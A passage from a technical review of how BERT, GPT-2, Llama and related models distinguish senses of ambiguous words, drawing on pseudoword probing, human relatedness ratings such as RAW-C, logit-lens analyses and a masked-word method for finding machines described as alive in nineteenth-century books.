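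The examples also suggest that pseudowords carry more than a word's sense. The pseudoword from "The event is in London" produced "London", "Dublin", "Edinburgh", "Paris" and "Sydney", all cities, whereas the one from "The event is in Canada" produced countries, even though "in" has the same place sense in both sentences. Likewise, "about" in "The clip is about a queen" can introduce any topic, but its pseudoword produced "woman", "girl", "man", "child" and "boy", all words for people.

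This is unsurprising because the search targets a contextual embedding. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) tested what such embeddings reveal about the surrounding words. In BERT and two other models, Klafka and Ettinger could recover every type of information they tested, often almost perfectly. A list that reproduces the embedding of "in" may well reproduce some properties of the neighbouring words too.

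Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, face a similar problem with next-word models of 117 million to 32 billion parameters. They took the activation at an ambiguous word in one sentence and inserted it at the same word in another sentence, where the word had a different sense. For homonyms, after swaps in the early layers, 23–34% of the top ten next words matched those for the source sentence. The match rose to 66–79% for the middle layers and 95–97% for the late layers. The late figure is close to guaranteed, because the final activation at a word determines the model's prediction of the next one. The middle figure is more informative, but as Scott and colleagues acknowledge, the activation already contains information from the context. The swap therefore transfers the first sentence's context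 along with the sense.

### Moving the pseudoword

A pseudoword that encoded only one sense of a word should work in any sentence that uses the word in that sense. Karidi and colleagues also tested this, by moving pseudowords between sentences. For example, "for" introduces a purpose in both "The book is for reading" and "The cup is for ____", so the pseudoword learned from the book sentence should make BERT predict something like "drinking" for the cup. In most of these tests, BERT either repeated the original word, here "reading", or predicted something incoherent. This suggests that a pseudoword is mostly specific to the sentence it was learned from.

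They then learned each pseudoword from 14 sentences that shared a sense, minimising the average of the squared differences:

z* = the z that minimises (1/14) × sum over i of ‖BERTᵢ(z) − xᵢ‖²

where i runs over the sentences. One list now has to serve 14 contexts, which should make it harder to store the details of any one of them. As a simpler alternative, they learned 14 separate pseudowords and averaged them. The test used nine new sentences for each of six senses, 54 in all.

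| Input at the ambiguous word | Top filler fits | Share of top five that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 17 of 54 (31.5%) | 31.9% |
| Average of 14 separate pseudowords | 6 of 54 (11.1%) | 14.8% |
| One pseudoword learned from 14 sentences | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 53.7% |

The jointly learned pseudoword did much better than the ordinary word, which is the study's best evidence that a sense can be carried from one sentence to another. But people had to decide beforehand which sentences shared a sense, so the method did not discover the senses. Some senses also go with a grammatical form. The auxiliary "had", for example, must be followed by a past participle, so its pseudoword could do well by carrying only grammatical information.

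*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) also relies on many examples. Its method adds a new word to a frozen model and trains only that word's input list, using texts that show a concept such as long answers. The training target is the text the model should produce, rather than the embedding of an existing word, so no ordinary list solves the problem from the start.

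### Sense voids

With pseudowords, researchers can also test inputs that correspond to no real word. Karidi and colleagues moved each one-sentence pseudoword in ten random directions and measured the change by cosine distance, which is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for the opposite direction. Up to a distance of 0.4, the top filler fitted the original sense in 74.9% of cases. The share fell to 36.3% between 0.6 and 1, and to 14.1% between 1.2 and 1.8. A distance of 0.4 is an angle of about 53 degrees, so a sense can persist despite a large change to the input.

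Farther from a pseudoword, they sometimes found "sense voids", regions where the fillers match no intelligible sense. For example, around the pseudoword from "The event is in Canada", the fillers changed at a distance of 0.6 from countries to "annual", "amateur" and "contested", none of which can complete the sentence.

They also moved in a straight line between pseudowords for two senses of the same word, using 40 pairs of sentences. On average, one sense gradually replaced the other. Between "in London" and "in August", the point 40% of the way along gave a mixture of "Toronto", "London", "June", "Dublin" and "Melbourne". Between "The dinner is on the plate" and "The dinner is on Wednesday", the same point gave "same", "usual" and "winner" before "evening" and "weekend". For some pairs, the change was abrupt instead. In a few cases, the pseudoword did not work even before it was moved.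 The one from "I had cake" produced "anxiety", "it" and "worry", and no foods.

The voids are weak evidence about how BERT represents meaning in ordinary text. BERT's training used only the fixed lists for its vocabulary, not inputs that fall between them. A void may therefore show only that BERT produces nonsense when given an unfamiliar input. The poor results of averaging 14 pseudowords may have the same cause, since the average of several workable inputs may not be workable itself.

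The study also did not ask people to fill the gaps after telling them which sense was meant. The researchers judged only whether BERT's fillers fitted a sense. People given "The event is in ____" and told that "in" introduces a place might well write "town" or "Hall B" rather than a capital city. The 77.6% is therefore evidence of how BERT construes the word, but not of whether people construe it the same way.

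### Changing the model instead of the word

Updating a model's parameters on a single sentence can be enough to produce an effect that follows word senses. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) train a masked model to fill the gap in a sentence like "A ____ quacks" with "glam" instead of "duck", which usually takes one to five training steps. They then look for other sentences in which "glam" has become more likely relative to "duck". If the model distinguishes the bird from the food, the change should spread mainly to other sentences about the bird.

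They applied this to 20 nouns with two to five senses each, using 100 Wikipedia sentences per noun. Their score is roughly the probability that the change spreads more between two sentences that use the noun in the same sense than between two that use it in different senses, so 0.5 is chance. Five trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.87, and untrained versions of the same models scored between 0.50 and 0.56. For "square", one model separated the shape, the company, the town square and the square number with a score of 0.94.

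Rozner and Shain use natural sentences and do not tell the models which ones share a sense, so their result avoids two weaknesses of the pseudoword test. But the noun is now the masked word, so the scores show only that the models treat contexts for the same sense as similar, which they might do just because those contexts share a topic.

### Pseudowords made from two real words

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) use "pseudoword" in a different sense, to mean a new spelling that replaces two real words in a model's training text. They wanted to compare ambiguity with underspecification, where a word is general and leaves details open. "Structalade" replaces "structure" and "marmalade", so it is ambiguous between two unrelated meanings. "Papango" replaces "papaya" and "mango", so it resembles a general word for both fruits.

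To build these words, Regneri and colleagues compared vectors for all pairs of sufficiently common words in two collections, one of cooking recipes and one of simple children's stories. For each collection, they made 50 pseudo-homonyms from the least similar pairs. They made another 50 pseudowords, which they call pseudo-hypernyms, from very similar pairs that they judged to belong to a common category. The cosine is −0.16 for "structure" and "marmalade", and 0.90 for "mango" and "papaya". Vector similarity is an imperfect guide to category because opposites also occur in similar contexts. One pseudo-hypernym, "dryet", combines "dry" and "wet".

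They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on different versions of the texts. When a pseudoword replaced every occurrence of its two components, the models predicted the next token more accurately. The gain closely followed the fall in the number of distinct tokens relative to the length of the text. When the pseudoword replaced only half of them, so that "marmalade" and "structalade" both remained in use, overall accuracy did not change significantly. Passages containing pseudo-homonyms were harder to predict than other passages, but those containing pseudo-hypernyms were not.

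Regneri and colleagues tested whether context disambiguates a pseudoword, using five pairs of sentence frames on the models trained with half replacement. One frame in each pair is neutral, and the other names a component of the pseudoword. A reference sentence replaces the pseudoword with that component.

| Sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | This is another structalade, like the other one. |
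| Disambiguating | This is another structalade, like the other marmalade. |
| Reference | This is another marmalade, like the other one. |

They recorded the model's activation at the end of each sentence and calculated how far naming a component moved it towards the reference sentence:

shift = ½ [cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁)] + ½ [cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂)]

Here x₀ is the activation for the neutral sentence, x₁ and x₂ are the activations for the sentences that name the first and second component, and y₁ and y₂ are the activations for the two reference sentences. Pseudo-homonyms shifted towards the named component in the middle layers, but pseudo-hypernyms hardly shifted. Pseudo-homonyms also leaned towards their more frequent component in neutral sentences.

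Regneri and colleagues interpret this as a difference in processing, where the models resolve ambiguity but can process a general word without narrowing its meaning. This is plausible, since a recipe for papango salad may work with either fruit. If they are right, a filler that suits only mangoes is poor evidence that a model has interpreted "papango" as a mango.

But as they note, the components of a pseudo-hypernym may be too similar for a shift to be visible. If the neutral "papango" sentence already has a cosine of 0.97 with the "mango" sentence, that cosine can rise by at most 0.03, whereas a "structalade" sentence that starts at 0.70 can rise by up to 0.30.

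The shift for pseudo-homonyms is also hard to interpret. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation at "structalade" cannot change when "marmalade" appears later, which is presumably why the measurement comes at the end of the sentence. But having just processed "marmalade" could by itself bring the activation closer to that of a sentence about marmalade. Replacing "structalade" with an unrelated word such as "spoon" would show how much of the shift occurs without the pseudo-homonym. The sentence frames also suit only nouns, while many of the pseudo-homonyms have components that are not nouns. "Miccasional", for example, combines "minus" and "occasional", and "occasional" has no clear meaning in "This is another occasional, like the other one".

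## Whether predictions, internal representations and human sense ratings agree

In Masked Pseudoword Probing, the researchers themselves judged which sense a filler fitted. A more independent standard comes from people who read two sentences and rate how related the meanings of a word are. Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, collected such ratings for 112 ambiguous English words. Each word appears in four short sentences, two for each of two senses, and the four usually differ in a single word:

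- He saw a fruit bat.
- He saw a furry bat.
- He saw a wooden bat.
- He saw a baseball bat.

Each word's four sentences make six pairs, so the 112 words give 672 pairs. Trott and Bergen used two dictionaries to sort the words into 38 homonyms, such as "bat", and 74 polysemes, such as "lamb" (the animal or its meat). Seventy-seven students rated the pairs from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The median rating was 4 when the sense was the same, 2 for two senses of a polyseme, and 0 for two senses of a homonym. Agreement among the students was high, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between one student's ratings and the mean of everyone else's.

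### How embeddings compare with the ratings

Trott and Bergen compared BERT with these ratings by calculating the cosine distance between its contextual embeddings of "bat" in the two sentences. If BERT represents meaning as people do, pairs with a large distance should have low ratings. They did, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−0.53 for ELMo, an older model). The average student reached 0.79 and the least typical 0.55, so BERT did about as well as the least typical student. A model could in principle match the group better than any of its members, because one person's ratings contain slips and quirks that a model need not share.

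*Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) introduced a Spanish counterpart, SAW-C, with ratings from 131 native speakers on a scale from 1 to 5. In SAW-C, the word that determines the noun's meaning usually follows it, as in "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de motor" (motor oil). The paper's main model was BETO, a Spanish version of BERT.

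| | English (RAW-C) | Spanish (SAW-C) |
|---|---|---|
| Words and sentence pairs | 112 and 672 | 102 and 812 |
| Average rater's correlation with the others | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Model's correlation with the ratings, ignoring sign | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Variation in ratings explained by cosine distance | 37% | 36% |
| Variation explained by sense labels | 66% | 61% |
| Variation explained by both | 71% | 66% |

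The 37% figure for English combines BERT and ELMo, and the English labels also distinguish homonyms from polysemes. In both languages, a simple label for whether two uses share a sense predicts the ratings much better than the model's distances do. The distances still improve the prediction when added to the labels, so they capture differences in relatedness that the labels don't. But in English the distances hardly distinguished homonyms from polysemes, a difference that was obvious to the students.

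Trott and Bergen also found that the relatedness predicted from the distances was too low for pairs with the same sense and too high for pairs with different senses of a homonym. They infer that people use rough categories, which make uses of one sense seem more related and different senses seem less related. That may be true, but the pattern would appear even without categories, because predictions from a regression on a noisy predictor vary less than the ratings. If the regression explains 37% of the variation, its predictions spread only 0.61 times as widely as the ratings (the square root of 0.37), so it tends to underrate the most related pairs and overrate the least related ones. The ratings alone cannot show whether BERT lacks the categories or whether cosine distance poorly measures what BERT represents.

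### Word meaning or context

A contextual embedding of "newspaper" may differ between two sentences because the word has a different sense, or only because the surrounding words are different. In *Assessing Polyseme Sense Similarity through Co-predication Acceptability and Contextualised Embedding Distance*, Haber and Poesio (2020) compared BERT with two kinds of human judgement that might help distinguish these causes. They used ten polysemes, including "newspaper", which can mean a company, an object or the content printed in that object.

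In one task, people rated how similar an ambiguous word's meaning was in two sentences. In the other, they rated how acceptable it was to use the word once with both meanings, which linguists call co-predication. For example, it sounds odd to write that a newspaper fired its editor and got wet from the rain. The similarity of BERT's embeddings correlated at 0.48 with acceptability. Its correlation with similarity of meaning was only 0.21 and was not statistically significant. Haber and Poesio suggested that the embeddings "might be better representations of context than encodings of word meaning". On this account, the embeddings reflect the kinds of context a word appears in, which helps predict whether two contexts can be combined in one sentence.

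Their follow-up, *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, removed most of the evidence for this. With 28 nouns and more ratings, the correlations for the same size of BERT were 0.64 with similarity of meaning and 0.56 with acceptability, and those for the larger BERT were 0.69 and 0.55. The paper attributes the change to more data, new ratings for noisy items, the removal of two proper nouns with unstable embeddings, and the addition of homonyms.

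Homonyms probably account for much of the overall correlation between BERT's similarities and people's ratings, because they widen the range of scores. People's average similarity rating fell from 0.89 to 0.73 when a polyseme changed sense, and from 0.96 to 0.17 when a homonym did. The larger BERT's similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.84 for polysemes and from 0.91 to 0.64 for homonyms. A model can therefore get a high overall correlation by recognising homonyms even if it ranks the senses of polysemes badly. BERT was weaker on finer patterns. As expected for such similar words, people's ratings of the senses of "newspaper" and "magazine" were closely correlated, at 0.89, compared with 0.65 in the larger BERT. Across all groups of similar polysemes, the correlation was 0.53 for people and 0.27 for the larger BERT.

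The follow-up also tested a cruder measure of context, the average of fixed word vectors over the whole sentence. This correlated at only 0.21 with similarity of meaning, so BERT's embeddings do more than average their surroundings. However, they do carry information about neighbouring words (see the previous section). In RAW-C, the embedding of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" might resemble the one in "roast lamb" just because both carry information about a cooking word. The distances would then agree with the ratings even if the model had nothing like a sense of "lamb".

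Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found some evidence of such traces in Pythia, a family of next-word models. They studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the activation at a later one. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, two heads drew heavily on the word before the ambiguous noun. Disabling them reduced the model's fit to the RAW-C ratings by about a fifth more than disabling other heads in the same layer. But when they inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads drew mostly on "of", because it drew on whatever word came immediately before the noun.

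In a model with 410 million parameters, several attention heads still attended to the deciding word after the insertion. Disabling six of them made almost no difference, perhaps because other heads perform the same function. Rivière and Trott leave open whether these heads treat ambiguous nouns differently from unambiguous ones. Comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork" could test this.

### Larger and multilingual models

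Model size matters a good deal on this task. On the RAW-C nouns, Rivière and Trott found that cosine distance explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the smallest Pythia model and 59.8% for the one with 6.9 billion parameters. They put the human level at 64%. The gains slowed as models grew, and the model with 410 million parameters already had 92% of the score of the largest, which has 12 billion.

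Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, compared 24 models (ten English, ten Spanish and four multilingual) that use context on both sides of a word, including relatives of BERT and RoBERTa. None surpassed the level of agreement among human raters. Larger models did better, but when each model was scored at its best layer, multilingual models explained 22 percentage points less of the variation in human ratings than single-language models of equal size.

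Trott and Rivière looked for reasons for the multilingual models' penalty. These models split more words into pieces and had embeddings that pointed in more similar directions. In Spanish, they also gave less attention to the deciding word. Together, these three factors statistically accounted for the whole penalty. However, once the other factors were included, more attention to the deciding word went with worse performance, the opposite of what Trott and Rivière had predicted. The analysis is correlational, so it does not show which factor, if any, causes the penalty.

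The largest of the 24 models has 560 million parameters, so the study is informative about the masked models that researchers use to produce fillers but much less so about the large models of 2026. It also suggests that a researcher who switches to a multilingual BERT to study a second language may find weaker sense distinctions that have nothing to do with that language.

### Surprisal and new senses

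In *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025) examined whether models accept new senses of familiar words to the same degree as people do. They compared a representation-based measure, like cosine distance, with surprisal, which researchers also use to predict reading times. The 190 English sentences came from an earlier psychological experiment, in which people rated them from 0 (no sense at all) to 100 (completely acceptable).

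| Type | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Existing sense | My dog chewed the tongue of my new shoes | 40 |
| New sense that follows a pattern | We can see the knee of the chair getting damaged | 70 |
| New sense without a pattern | My brother painted the curry of the controller in blue | 80 |

Using "knee" for part of an object follows a pattern, because English already uses "leg" and other body parts this way. English has no such pattern for foods. People tended to find the critical word less acceptable when it was less expected. Its surprisal correlated with acceptability at −0.78 for the larger RoBERTa, −0.68 for the larger BERT and −0.65 for two Llama models. Surprisal also differed between the three types of sentence. Like people, RoBERTa and Llama favoured patterns that many words follow over rare ones, but they did not distinguish medium from high regularity, which people did.

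The embedding measure was the similarity between the critical word and the average of the whole sentence. Its best correlations ranged from 0.66 in an early layer of one Llama model to −0.58 in a late layer of the smaller RoBERTa. With signs that change from model to model, it is hard to interpret. (In French, surprisal at the critical word showed no significant correlation, but there were only 42 sentences.)

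The result for RoBERTa is good evidence for the first inference, from fillers to what the context makes likely, but weaker evidence for the second. RoBERTa assigned the probability while "knee" was masked, so the word was not in its input to be interpreted. The output formula suggests a simpler explanation. In "the ____ of the chair", the list h should lie close to the fixed lists for "leg", "arm" and "back". The fixed list for "knee" probably lies near those for "leg" and "arm", which would give "knee" a higher score than "curry" whether or not the model could interpret "the knee of the chair".

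The Llama result is odder. Llama processes text from left to right, so its surprisal at "knee" depends only on "We can see the" and not on the chair, which is mentioned later. In most of the examples that Temerko and colleagues give, the words that reveal the new sense also follow the critical word. The correlation of −0.65 therefore cannot come mainly from the new sense's effect on Llama's surprisal in sentences like these. Other differences between the items, such as how often people write about painting a curry, probably explain part of it and could also contribute to RoBERTa's score.

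### Reading predictions off intermediate layers

Scott and colleagues, whose swaps between sentences came up in the previous section, measured representations and predictions at the same points in the network. Their main finding was that ambiguous words lead to divergent predictions from convergent representations. The three models, from smallest to largest, were GPT-2, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5.

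The logit lens applies a model's output formula to the activation after an earlier layer instead of the last one. This gives the next word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Scott and colleagues did this for a word in two contexts, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device. They had 156 to 167 pairs of contexts for homonyms and 86 to 94 for polysemes, depending on the model. To compare the resulting predictions P and Q they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

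D(P, Q) = sum over words of P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. They also calculated the cosine distance between the two activations. The figures below are typical distances for homonyms.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

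Distances peaked in the middle layers and then fell. In GPT-2 they stayed well above their early level, and in Qwen they rose again in the last layer. The divergence between predictions, however, kept growing through the layers. In GPT-2 it averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. The results for polysemes were similar.

This is consistent, because cosine and softmax depend on different things. In an example with invented values, each activation has only three numbers. The second is the score for "boat" and the third is the score for "teller".

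| | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in a river context | (2, 1, 0) | (10, 3, 0) |
| "Bank" in a money context | (2, 0, 1) | (10, 0, 3) |
| Cosine distance | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Odds of "boat" to "teller", river context | 2.7 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Odds of "boat" to "teller", money context | 1 to 2.7 | 1 to 20 |
| Divergence, with these two words only | 0.46 | 2.7 |

The first number is the same in both contexts, so it makes the activations point in more similar directions. It doesn't affect the choice between the two words, which depends on the second and third numbers. The cosine distance shrinks by more than half, while the predictions become much more different. Real models can behave similarly, since a few numbers in an activation often dominate the cosine.

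### Whether the split comes from word senses

The split in these three models may not have much to do with ambiguity. Scott and colleagues ran a control on Llama that measured distances, but not predictions, for words whose sense stays the same, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances were much smaller than for homonyms but followed the same pattern, rising from 0.11 in the early layers to 0.22 in the middle ones and falling to 0.19 in the late ones. The rise and fall may therefore be a general feature of how Llama processes a word in two contexts. The homonym sentences also differ far more from each other than the reordered ones do, which could partly explain why their distances were larger.

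The divergence figures are suspiciously large. An average of 16.5 means that the words GPT-2 rates as likely in one context are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other, even though "and" or "is" could follow "bank" in either sense. One possible cause is the lens. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying each activation directly by the output lists, whereas these models normally rescale the activation first. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so without rescaling the distributions become sharper and further apart even if the contexts differ no more than before. Some late-layer distributions in Llama had practically all their probability on one word, which made the divergence infinite.

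A further difficulty is that these models read from left to right. One pair that passed the checks for all three models is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the models' activations and next-word predictions there must be identical too. But Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions differed by a set amount, so they must have checked this pair at a later position. If they also took their main measurements later, they compared "writing" with "pigs" rather than two readings of "pen". If they took them at "pen", both the distance and the divergence were zero.

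The same problem affects the swap, the strongest part of the study because it tests cause and effect. Scott and colleagues illustrate it with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Swapping two identical activations at "bank" would change nothing. The two sentences in each pair shared less than 40% of their top ten predictions before a swap, but the match reported earlier for late-layer swaps was about 95%. So at most about one pair in twelve could have had identical activations at the swapped position. Either such pairs were rare, or the swap took place later in the sentence, where it could transfer "money" itself along with any effect "money" had on the reading of "bank".

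### What a split would mean for the second inference

A small cosine distance between two readings is poor evidence that a model lacks the internal difference the second inference requires. In the invented example, the late activations are nearly parallel but still produce opposite predictions. So when the fillers suggest that a model has distinguished two senses, it may have done so even if the embeddings look alike. The modest correlations with RAW-C could therefore understate how well some models distinguish senses.

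Capone and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to follow instructions rated the similarity of word meanings somewhat as people do, but that these ratings had little relation to the similarity of the models' own embeddings. Scott and colleagues propose their own result as an explanation. Similar representations that led to different predictions would produce such a mismatch, but Scott and colleagues did not test whether this happened in those models.

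A large distance between embeddings is not sufficient evidence either. When Scott and colleagues set the activations of one layer in Llama to zero, the distances in later layers fell by only 4% to 14% on average, while the divergence between next-word predictions almost disappeared. Zeroing a layer removes far more than the sense of a word, so the experiment does not show where the model represents the sense, but it does show that researchers need to test whether a difference between embeddings affects predictions.

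Diverging predictions don't establish a difference in construal either, since almost any change in context alters the predicted next word. A difference in the model's representation of the ambiguous word would count as evidence if transplanting it changed the predictions in the way the other sense requires. RAW-C's nouns suit this test because "fruit" and "baseball" come before "bat", so a left-to-right model can use them when it processes the noun. Repeating the swap with an unambiguous noun after the same two modifiers would show how much of the effect comes from the modifier alone. The question is still open for BERT because all three models in the study were next-word models. In BETO, the gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs was widest at layer 6 of 12, but the later layers predicted human ratings just as well.

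## Detecting when nineteenth-century writers described machines as alive

Besides showing how a model interprets an ambiguous word, masked-word predictions can describe the surrounding text, for instance by identifying passages in which a writer treats a machine as a living thing. Living with Machines, a British project on nineteenth-century industrialisation, sought such passages in tens of thousands of digitised books. A keyword search can't pick them out because the word "machine" looks the same whether the writer describes the machine as lifeless or alive. In *Living Machines*, Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues (2020) instead hid the machine word and checked whether BERT predicted a word for something living in its place. If it did, they classified the sentence as an example of atypical animacy, the description of a normally lifeless thing as living.

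### From fillers to an animacy score

The first example is "And why should one say that the machine does not live?" With "machine" masked, the highest-scoring predictions are "man" (5.08), "person" (4.45), "other" (4.19), "child" (4.16), "king" (4.15), "patient" (4.12), "one" (4.11) and "stranger" (4.11).

Software then looks up each filler in WordNet, the electronic dictionary. Many fillers have several senses. A "dresser", for example, can be a person or a piece of furniture. The software compares the original sentence with WordNet's definition of each sense and picks the closest match. If that sense falls under WordNet's heading for living things, which covers people, animals, plants and microorganisms, the filler gets an animacy value a of 1, and otherwise 0. WordNet has no pronouns, so a separate list marks words like "she" and "him" as living. The animacy of the sentence is the average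 of these values, weighted by the fillers' scores s:

A = sum of s(w) × a(w) / sum of s(w)

If "other" and "one" count as not living and the remaining six fillers as living, A is 0.76 for the example. The listed scores are too large to be probabilities and are presumably the inputs to softmax. Weighting the fillers by the softmax probabilities instead would give "man" more influence and raise A to 0.80.

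A sentence counts as animate if A is above a threshold. Coll Ardanuy and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but they used 178 labelled sentences to choose the threshold and the number of fillers.

Because the machine word is masked, a high score supports only the first inference, that the context makes living things likely. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023), which asks whether models adapt to atypical animacy as human brains do, accordingly describes this approach as using a model to label animacy, not as studying how models process it. A high score also does not mean that the writer thought of the machine as alive. The sentence "the machine does not live" would probably produce much the same fillers, because people usually write about living and not living when they write about people.

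### How people judged the sentences

To build a test set, Coll Ardanuy and colleagues searched the British Library's digitised books for 19 words, including "machine", "engine", "boiler" and "locomotive". Most of the sentences they found describe machines as lifeless objects, so they ran several detection methods over the sentences and drew a fixed number from each quarter of the animacy scale. This gave them enough unusual cases to study, but the sample can't be used to estimate how often writers described machines as alive.

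The researchers gave six annotators, including historians, literary scholars and computational linguists, 100 sentences that contained "machine" or "machines". In the first task, the annotators saw each sentence with that word masked and, reading as literally as possible, chose the most likely of three fillers: "human", "horse" or "machine". They chose "machine" in 62% of their answers, though it was always the right one. Their agreement was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If the other answers were split evenly between "human" and "horse", two annotators would have agreed on about 63% of the sentences, compared with 46% by chance.

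This task is the closest human equivalent of BERT's. Even with only three options, experts often couldn't tell that the sentence was about a machine, so BERT isn't necessarily misreading a sentence when it predicts "man". But the task doesn't measure animacy, because all three words fit a sentence like "The ____ stopped at the gate", and an annotator who picks "horse" is only guessing which word is most common there.

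In the second task, annotators rated the machine in the same 100 sentences from −2 (definitely inanimate) to 2 (definitely animate), with no neutral option. Agreement was still only 0.43, and reducing the ratings to positive and negative didn't raise it much. One annotator would often rate a machine as highly animate while another rated it as highly inanimate, so they differed in more than how readily they used extreme ratings.

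They disagreed most about similes and metaphors, such as these:

- "He is himself but a mere machine"
- "Our servants, like mere machines, move on their mercenary track without feeling"
- "My companions treated me as a machine"

Some annotators thought the comparison relies on machines being lifeless and makes the person lifeless too. Others pictured an automaton, part human and part machine, so that the comparison brought the machine to life. Both readings are reasonable, and the sentence gives no grounds for choosing between them. Such comparisons were common. Wilson (2023), in *Stop Press! The Living Machine*, reports from the project's later work on books and newspapers that "mere" was among the most common modifiers of "machine", and that writers used "mere machine" to express disdain for machines and for people who behaved like them.

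Five of the annotators then wrote guidelines. A machine counted as animate if the text gave it traits of living things, skills specific to humans, feelings or a soul. The similes also counted as animate, but a second label, humanness, separated them from other cases. Humanness was true if the text portrayed the machine as sentient and capable of human emotions, and false if the comparison served to dehumanise someone. On 100 new sentences, agreement rose to 0.74 for animacy and was 0.50 for humanness.

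Part of the increase came from a new rule that a "mere machine" counts as alive, which settled the hardest question annotators had disagreed about. Most of them had helped to write the rule. The 0.74 therefore shows that trained people can apply the definition fairly consistently. The 0.43 is more relevant to the third inference, from a model's construal to a person's, because it reflects how these readers understood the machines before they had a shared rule. Where readers construe a machine differently, there is no common construal for a detector to match.

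The finished dataset has 593 sentences, after some were removed because "boiler" referred to a person. Of the 593, 201 are labelled animate, and 81 of those are also labelled as having humanness. The animate label on the other 120, which are most of the animate cases, depends heavily on the decision about dehumanising comparisons.

That decision probably also helped the masking method. In "My companions treated me as a ____", the missing word should name something a person can be treated as, such as a servant or a child. BERT will predict words for people because the sentence is about a person, whether or not the writer thinks of machines as alive. The fillers that Coll Ardanuy and colleagues list for sentences without humanness fit this explanation, since they include "soldier", "coward", "savage" and "slave", all words that writers applied to people. If the guidelines had treated the similes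 as inanimate, as some annotators thought they should, the same fillers would have counted as errors.

Coll Ardanuy and colleagues think the words "slave" and "savage" reflect how nineteenth-century writers denied some people full humanity. They may well be right, but these predictions come from only one model, tuned on books from before 1850. "Treated me as a slave" is still an ordinary phrase, so we would need to compare a present-day model's predictions for the same sentences to tell what is specific to the period.

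### How accurate the method is

Coll Ardanuy and colleagues compared masking with classifiers they trained on labelled sentences. One dataset was the machine sentences, of which they kept 415 for testing. The other, Stories, has 18,708 sentences from translated stories, including folk tales. The F-score combines precision (the share of sentences assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of that class's sentences that the method finds), averaged over the animate and inanimate classes. The ranking score, mean average precision, is higher when a method consistently ranks animate sentences above inanimate ones.

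| Method | Stories, F-score | Machines, F-score | Machines, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner class | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BERT classifier, target word only | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| BERT classifier, word and nearby words | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| BERT classifier, nearby words only | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Masking, one sentence | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Masking, with neighbouring sentences | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
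| The same, BERT tuned on the sentence's period | – | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The same, BERT tuned on books before 1850 | – | 0.79 | 0.78 |

In Stories, the word itself nearly always shows whether the thing it names is alive, as with "a merchant's daughter" or "the noise of the leaves", so hiding it removes the best evidence. Even without the word, a classifier given three words on each side scored 0.85, higher than masking with neighbouring sentences. Context therefore contains more information about animacy than the fillers capture, at least for a classifier trained on 13,000 labelled sentences.

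For the machine sentences, a classifier given only the machine word scored 0.71, even though a word such as "engine" can appear in either class. This is probably because some of the 13 machine words in the dataset are animate more often than others. All the similes above use "machine" or "machines", and a writer is less likely to insult someone by calling them a boiler. Masking should therefore be compared with 0.71 rather than 0.40, which makes its advantage real but modest. The ranking scores differ more, at 0.80 for masking and 0.51 for the word-only classifier, because a classifier given only 13 different words can produce only 13 different scores.

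The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. They were trained on only 178 machine sentences and used at most three words of context on each side, while masking could use up to three sentences. The comparison shows that masking is a good choice for researchers with few labels, but not that it is better in general.

A search through whole books would also produce a higher share of false alarms than the test did, because sentences that describe machines as alive are rare there. The reported figures are consistent with masking getting about 78% of each class right. If one machine sentence in a hundred were animate (an invented figure), then in 10,000 sentences the method would find 78 of the 100 animate ones and wrongly flag about 2,200 others. A historian would have to read about 29 flagged sentences for each real case. Ordinary sentences are probably easier to classify than those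 in the test set, which would reduce the false alarms, but the method is still better suited to finding passages worth reading than to counting them.

### Fillers change with the training text

The last two rows of the table use versions of BERT that Coll Ardanuy and colleagues tuned on books from four periods, so that the fillers would reflect the language of the time. To illustrate the differences, they gave all four versions the sentence "They were told that the ____ stopped working". The last column below shows the share of the nine listed fillers' total score that belongs to words for people, excluding "one".

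| Training period | Leading fillers | Share for people |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1850 | man, prisoners, men, book, people | 0.58 |
| 1850–1875 | men, people, miners, engine, women | 0.59 |
| 1875–1890 | men, miners, machines, people, engine | 0.58 |
| 1890–1900 | mercury, machinery, machine, mine, mill | 0.21 |

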